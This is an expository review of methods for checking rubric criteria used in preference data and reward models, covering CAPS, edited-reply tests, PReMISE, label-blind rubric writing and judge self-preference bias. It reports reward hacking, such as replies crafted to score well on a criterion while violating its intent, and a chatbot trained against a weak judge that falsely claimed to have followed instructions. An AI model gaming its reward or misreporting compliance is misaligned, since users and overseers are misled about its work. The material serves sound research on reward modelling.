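In Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), Wang and colleagues start with a criterion and end with a preference pair:

1. A model writes realistic requests for which the criterion might matter, without stating the criterion in them.
2. A pool of models writes 20 replies to each request.
3. A judge with the criterion rates how well each reply meets it, from 1 to 10. In a separate call, the same model rates the reply's overall quality without the criterion. Each score is the median of three ratings.
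4. A program discards the request unless replies that meet the criterion also get higher blind scores.
5. The program pairs replies that meet the criterion with replies that violate it, then filters and ranks the pairs.

The fourth step is the Empirical Activation Test. Replies that score above 7 with the criterion form one group, and those below 7 form the other. Each group needs at least two replies. The test then computes

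d = (mean blind score of satisfying replies − mean blind score of violating replies) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the blind scores within the groups. The request passes if d is between 0.5 and 2.0. The test has to use blind scores because the other scores define the groups, so they would differ even if the criterion were irrelevant. A criterion about citing sources should fail for a request for a poem. The upper limit removes trivial contrasts, such as replies in the wrong language, and statistical accidents. If every satisfying reply scores 7 and every violating one scores 6, s is zero and d is infinite, although the groups differ by one point.

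The fifth step works on individual pairs. Let Δ_A be the satisfying reply's lead when the judge has the criterion, and Δ_B its lead when the judge doesn't. The attribution ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair needs a ratio of at least 0.6. With leads of 5 and 3, the ratio is 5/5 = 1 and the pair passes. With leads of 2 and 5, it is 2/5 = 0.4 and the pair fails, because something other than the criterion probably produced most of the difference in quality. The blind lead must also be between 1 and 5 points.

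The program ranks the remaining pairs by AR × Δ_B, which equals the smaller of the two leads. A pair with leads of 5 and 3 therefore ranks the same as a pair with leads of 3 and 5, although the second seems more likely to contain a confounder (another difference that explains the preference).

In a medical example, a patient with high triglycerides wants a drug that won't harm her muscles, and the criterion requires omega-3 fatty acids. The reply that recommends them scores 9 with the criterion and 8 without it. A fluent reply that wrongly recommends fenofibrate scores 1 with the criterion and 6 without it. The correct reply leads by 8 points with the criterion and 2 without it, so the ratio is 1. This criterion comes close to stating the correct answer, which may be why it changed the judge's rating so much.

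### Confounders that pass

The ratio is 1 whenever the criterion lead is larger than the blind lead, so confounders that offset each other can go unnoticed. Suppose reply B about ibuprofen leads by 5 points on citing sources. A blind judge gives it 1 extra point for the sources and 4 for the fuller warnings, then takes off 2 for length. The blind lead is 3, so the ratio is 1, even though the warnings added four times as many points as the sources.

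The activation test may not catch this either, because the replies come from models of different sizes. If the larger models cite more sources and give better advice, replies with sources will get higher blind scores even when the sources add nothing. Wang and colleagues expect stylistic differences between models to raise the blind lead more than the criterion lead, which would lower the ratio, but a stronger model may do better on both.

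### Did the checks improve the training data?

Wang and colleagues compared DPO on 20,000 CAPS pairs with DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| CAPS | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |

CAPS also led on all four tests with Qwen3-14B, but the two datasets contain different requests and replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks. The next table is more useful for that purpose because every trained model in it learned from the same pool of replies. PLawBench tests legal reasoning.

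| How the pairs were selected | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| CAPS without the activation test or the ratio | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| CAPS with the activation test only | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| CAPS with both, but no ranking | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Full CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Removing both checks reduced the gain on IFBench by about two-thirds but the gain on PLawBench by only a quarter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the legal criteria, which come from Chinese statutes, already fit their requests closely. Each result comes from a single training run. The IFBench scores are consistent with a 300-prompt test, where two points would be six prompts, so the order of the rows is more informative than the difference between any two adjacent rows.

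When the number of criteria was fixed at 5,000, the advantage over human-labelled data was smaller. Training on 6,500 CAPS pairs gave a score of 32.3 on IFBench, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 original pairs. Adding more CAPS pairs didn't help.

The general criteria in these experiments were also written backward, since a model had extracted them from HelpSteer3's labelled pairs. One requires several rephrasings of a sentence "rather than offering a single, potentially altered version", which sounds like a description of the reply that lost. CAPS tests such criteria on new requests and new replies, where a criterion that only hints at which old reply won should seldom improve quality. Developers could therefore use CAPS to screen backward-written criteria they already have.

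DPO trains on only the request and the two replies, without the criterion. The model can acquire better default behaviour from these pairs, but it can't learn to follow a criterion that a user states. Even with the criteria restored, teaching that would take reversed-preference pairs, because the blind judge also chooses the preferred reply in every existing pair.

### Editing one property at a time

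CAPS compares replies that happen to differ in many ways. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, create the difference deliberately. They build a separate rubric for each request, and test each proposed criterion c with two pairs of replies:

1. A model writes a reply that meets c, then edits it as little as possible so that it violates c.
2. The model writes the best reply it can that violates c, then edits it to meet c.

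All four replies must meet the criteria already in the rubric, and a verifier checks this. The new criterion is added to the rubric only if a model prefers the reply that meets it in both pairs, so a tie counts against it.

The second pair is necessary because removing a property can damage a reply in other ways. In one example, the request is to pick the prime number from 21, 27, 29 and 33, and the proposed criterion is that the reply should check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a reply leaves a bare answer, which looks worse. But a reply written without them can explain in one sentence that only 29 isn't divisible by 3. Splitting that sentence into two steps adds nothing, so the criterion fails.

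The same design could test an explanation of a human label. For the ibuprofen pair, a developer could remove the links from reply B and add links to a strong reply that has none. If only the removal changed people's choices, it may have damaged the text, for example by leaving references to missing sources. Yang and colleagues use a language model rather than people as the comparator, so a criterion that passes their test explains that model's preferences.

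Reading a criterion is a poor substitute for testing it. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked models which version of each rubric was better. On rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91% when it compared replies that followed them. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. Across two models and three benchmarks, judging by text did worse than chance in five of six cases, presumably because an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough.

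The finished rubrics averaged 79.2% accuracy on nine sets of preference pairs, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.3% for rubrics revised by comparing their text. Accuracy was 76.1% using only the first pair of replies and 77.3% using only the second.

The rubrics helped less consistently when used as rewards for training chatbots. With the new rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 29.1 to 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the best earlier method. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 40.2 to 44.0, compared with 43.9 for the best earlier method.

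Yang and colleagues also derive what adding a criterion should be worth, under idealized training that makes every reply meet the rubric and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. The improvement in average quality is

(1 − p_c) Δ_c

where p_c is the share of rubric-satisfying replies that already meet c, and Δ_c is the difference in average quality between those that do and those that don't. If 90% already meet it and the difference is 2 points, the criterion adds only 0.2.

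This Δ_c includes the effects of confounders because it compares replies as the model naturally writes them. A criterion with no value of its own can therefore improve the average if the model's better replies tend to meet it. Edited pairs come closer to measuring the effect of the criterion itself, so the theory and the implementation can give different results for the same criterion.

### Criteria that point the wrong way

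A less demanding check compares a general criterion with many existing labels. *PReMISE* extracts criteria from 1,000 labelled pairs, merges similar ones and keeps about 20. The first version of its method favoured criteria that often distinguished the two replies. Length often distinguishes them, but the longer reply may be preferred only half the time. The second version scores both replies on each criterion and keeps the criterion only if the preferred reply scores higher often enough.

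This selection raised a judge's accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. Much of the gain seems to have come from removing bad guidance, since the improved criteria didn't always beat using none. In one setup, the judge Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% both with the improved criteria and with none, and the smaller Qwen3-32B did better without criteria.

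A criterion can point in the right direction on ordinary replies and still be easy to exploit. *PReMISE* tests this by having a model write replies that should score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, such as replies with citations that don't support their claims. A judge scores the replies, and a verifier model decides whether the high-scoring ones are exploits. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time against the original criteria and 43.2% after the selection by direction. Rewriting the original criteria with explicit exclusions and limits on scores lowered the rate to 36.0%. These rates are approximate. When people checked 22 replies that the verifier had called exploits, they agreed with it on 16.

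The attack is relevant to training because a chatbot under reinforcement learning also searches for replies that score well.

### Keeping the label out of the prompt

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid the leaked label by changing what the model knows when it writes. For their reward model, ReVeR, a teacher model reads only the user's instruction and writes a rubric with hard rules and graded principles. It then scores each reply in a separate conversation, running code where a rule concerns something countable. The total score is

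S = Σ sᵢ + Σ pⱼ / (101 |P|)

where sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets hard rule i and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is its score from 0 to 100 on principle j, and |P| is the number of principles. The second term is always below 1, so principles only separate replies that meet equally many hard rules.

The procedure uses the human label only after all this text has been written. A program keeps the example if the preferred reply scored higher, which was true of 30,310 of the 41,388 pairs. Of the discarded pairs, 74.2% scored the other reply higher, 19.5% were ties and 6.3% had invalid output. Because the label comes last, this consistency filter can select a rubric but cannot influence what it says. Liu and Wang call the procedure label-blind distillation. It hides the answer from the writer, whereas derive-first instructions and skeletons try to limit the influence of an answer the writer can see.

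Two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on the results, one to write rubrics and one to judge, averaged 68.1% on eleven sets of preference pairs, up from 57.0% before training. The 8-billion-parameter model from *OpenRubrics*, whose training rubrics came from ranked replies, averaged 63.9%. ReVeR also has a newer base model and a judge that runs code, so its higher score can't be attributed to label-blind writing alone.

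Comparing criteria with rubrics that experts wrote from the instruction alone comes closer to testing whether the criteria explain a preference. On instruction-following prompts, 48.3% of ReVeR's criteria matched an expert's, compared with 26.4% for the *OpenRubrics* model. The *OpenRubrics* model, which was trained on label-informed rubrics, covered a similar share of the experts' criteria (43.8%, compared with 47.2% for ReVeR) but added more that the experts hadn't listed. It may simply write longer rubrics, which would lower its match rate whatever the reason for the extra length.

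Liu and Wang then used reinforcement learning to reward the rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to pick the labelled winner. This made the rubrics slightly better at predicting labels, raising average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, but worse at describing the task. The share of criteria that matched an expert's fell from 48.3% to 39.0% on instruction-following prompts and from 37.5% to 29.3% on chat. The writer dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy. Ties earned no reward, and a graded quality can separate two replies that both meet or both fail an explicit requirement.

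Label-blind criteria can't explain every preference, because an annotator may have chosen B for a reason nobody would infer from the request. Like ordinary consistency filters, this filter also keeps only rubrics that support the labelled winner.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | Irrelevant criterion | Confounded pair | Leaked label | Judge bias | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency filter | Rarely | No | No | If it contradicts the label | One judgement per pair |
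| Activation test | Yes | No | Often | No | 20 replies and 120 ratings per request |
| Attribution ratio | No | Sometimes | No | No | None beyond the activation test |
| Edited replies | Yes | Yes, if the edits are clean | Often | No | Four replies, two comparisons and verification per criterion |
| Direction across labelled pairs | Usually | No | Often | If it contradicts the labels | Two scores per criterion for each pair |
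| Writing without the label | Sometimes | No | Prevents it | If it contradicts the label | One rubric and two judgements per pair |

The "Leaked label" entries cover criteria that describe a particular winner. Such a criterion will often fail on other replies, but it can pass if it happens to name something generally useful.

Leaving the label out of the prompt takes almost no extra work, so it makes sense as the default for new criteria. Edited replies give the best evidence about confounders, but the editing must be repeated for every criterion and every request. *Rubrics on Trial* runs up to ten rounds of proposals per request, and most of the improvement comes in the early rounds. For a large dataset, editing a random sample would at least give an estimate of how many criteria are spurious. Reversed-preference pairs and partial-input baselines are still needed to test whether a trained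 judge uses its criterion.

### One model family in every role

Most of these checks depend on a language model's judgment of quality. In CAPS, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the requests and gives both sets of ratings. In the main version of *Rubrics on Trial*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes the criteria, writes and edits the replies, and compares them. When one model fills all these roles, a criterion can pass every check because it matches that model's own taste.

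Suppose the model gives 2 extra points to any reply with headings, and the criterion is that a reply should be well organized. Without this bias, the reply with headings would lead by 2 points with the criterion and by 0 on blind quality, so CAPS would reject the pair. With the bias, the leads are 4 and 2, the ratio is 1 and the pair passes, because hiding the criterion from the blind judge doesn't remove its bias toward headings. Edited replies don't reveal the problem either, because the model prefers the version with headings in both pairs.

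Rubrics don't reliably remove such biases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers with a rubric ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges did, compared with 1.26 without a rubric on a smaller set of questions. On HealthBench, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, in one case by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in two recent models graded with rubrics, but it tested only one model from each family. The size of the bias varies across these studies, so a developer has to measure it for the judge in use.

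A judge may also respond to the rubric's wording more than to the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rubric text alone carried information about a judge's verdicts. This is like the criterion-only baseline, but it predicts the judge's verdicts instead of the annotators' labels. When the study kept the rubric fixed and replaced a reply that met it with one that violated it, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. The judge is small and some of the replies may have been faulty, but a judge like this would make the activation test and the ratio nearly meaningless.

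Using several model families helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three models from other companies on 50 pairs. The attribution ratios correlated at 0.83 to 0.84 with the originals, and the preference reversed in 2 to 8% of pairs. The results are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of DeepSeek's, but the agreement could also reflect a shared bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges often erred on the same examples, which may be why combining their votes didn't help. More computation may not help either, since *RubricBench* reports that self-generated rubrics stayed worse than human ones no matter how much computation models used at test time.

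Code provides independent evidence for the few criteria it can check. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, the user wanted the letter "p" at least 15 times. One reply had 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while a judge that only read the replies chose wrongly in all six of its runs. Liu and Wang then trained chatbots using the two judges as rewards. The chatbot trained with the reading judge claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of 541 IFEval replies, up from 1 before training, and its strict IFEval accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The chatbots trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims.

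To test whether the four links made the ibuprofen reply better, a developer can show one group of people the reply with its links and another group the reply without them, each beside the same alternative, and compare how often people choose each version. No program can settle this by counting links, and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's stated reasons.
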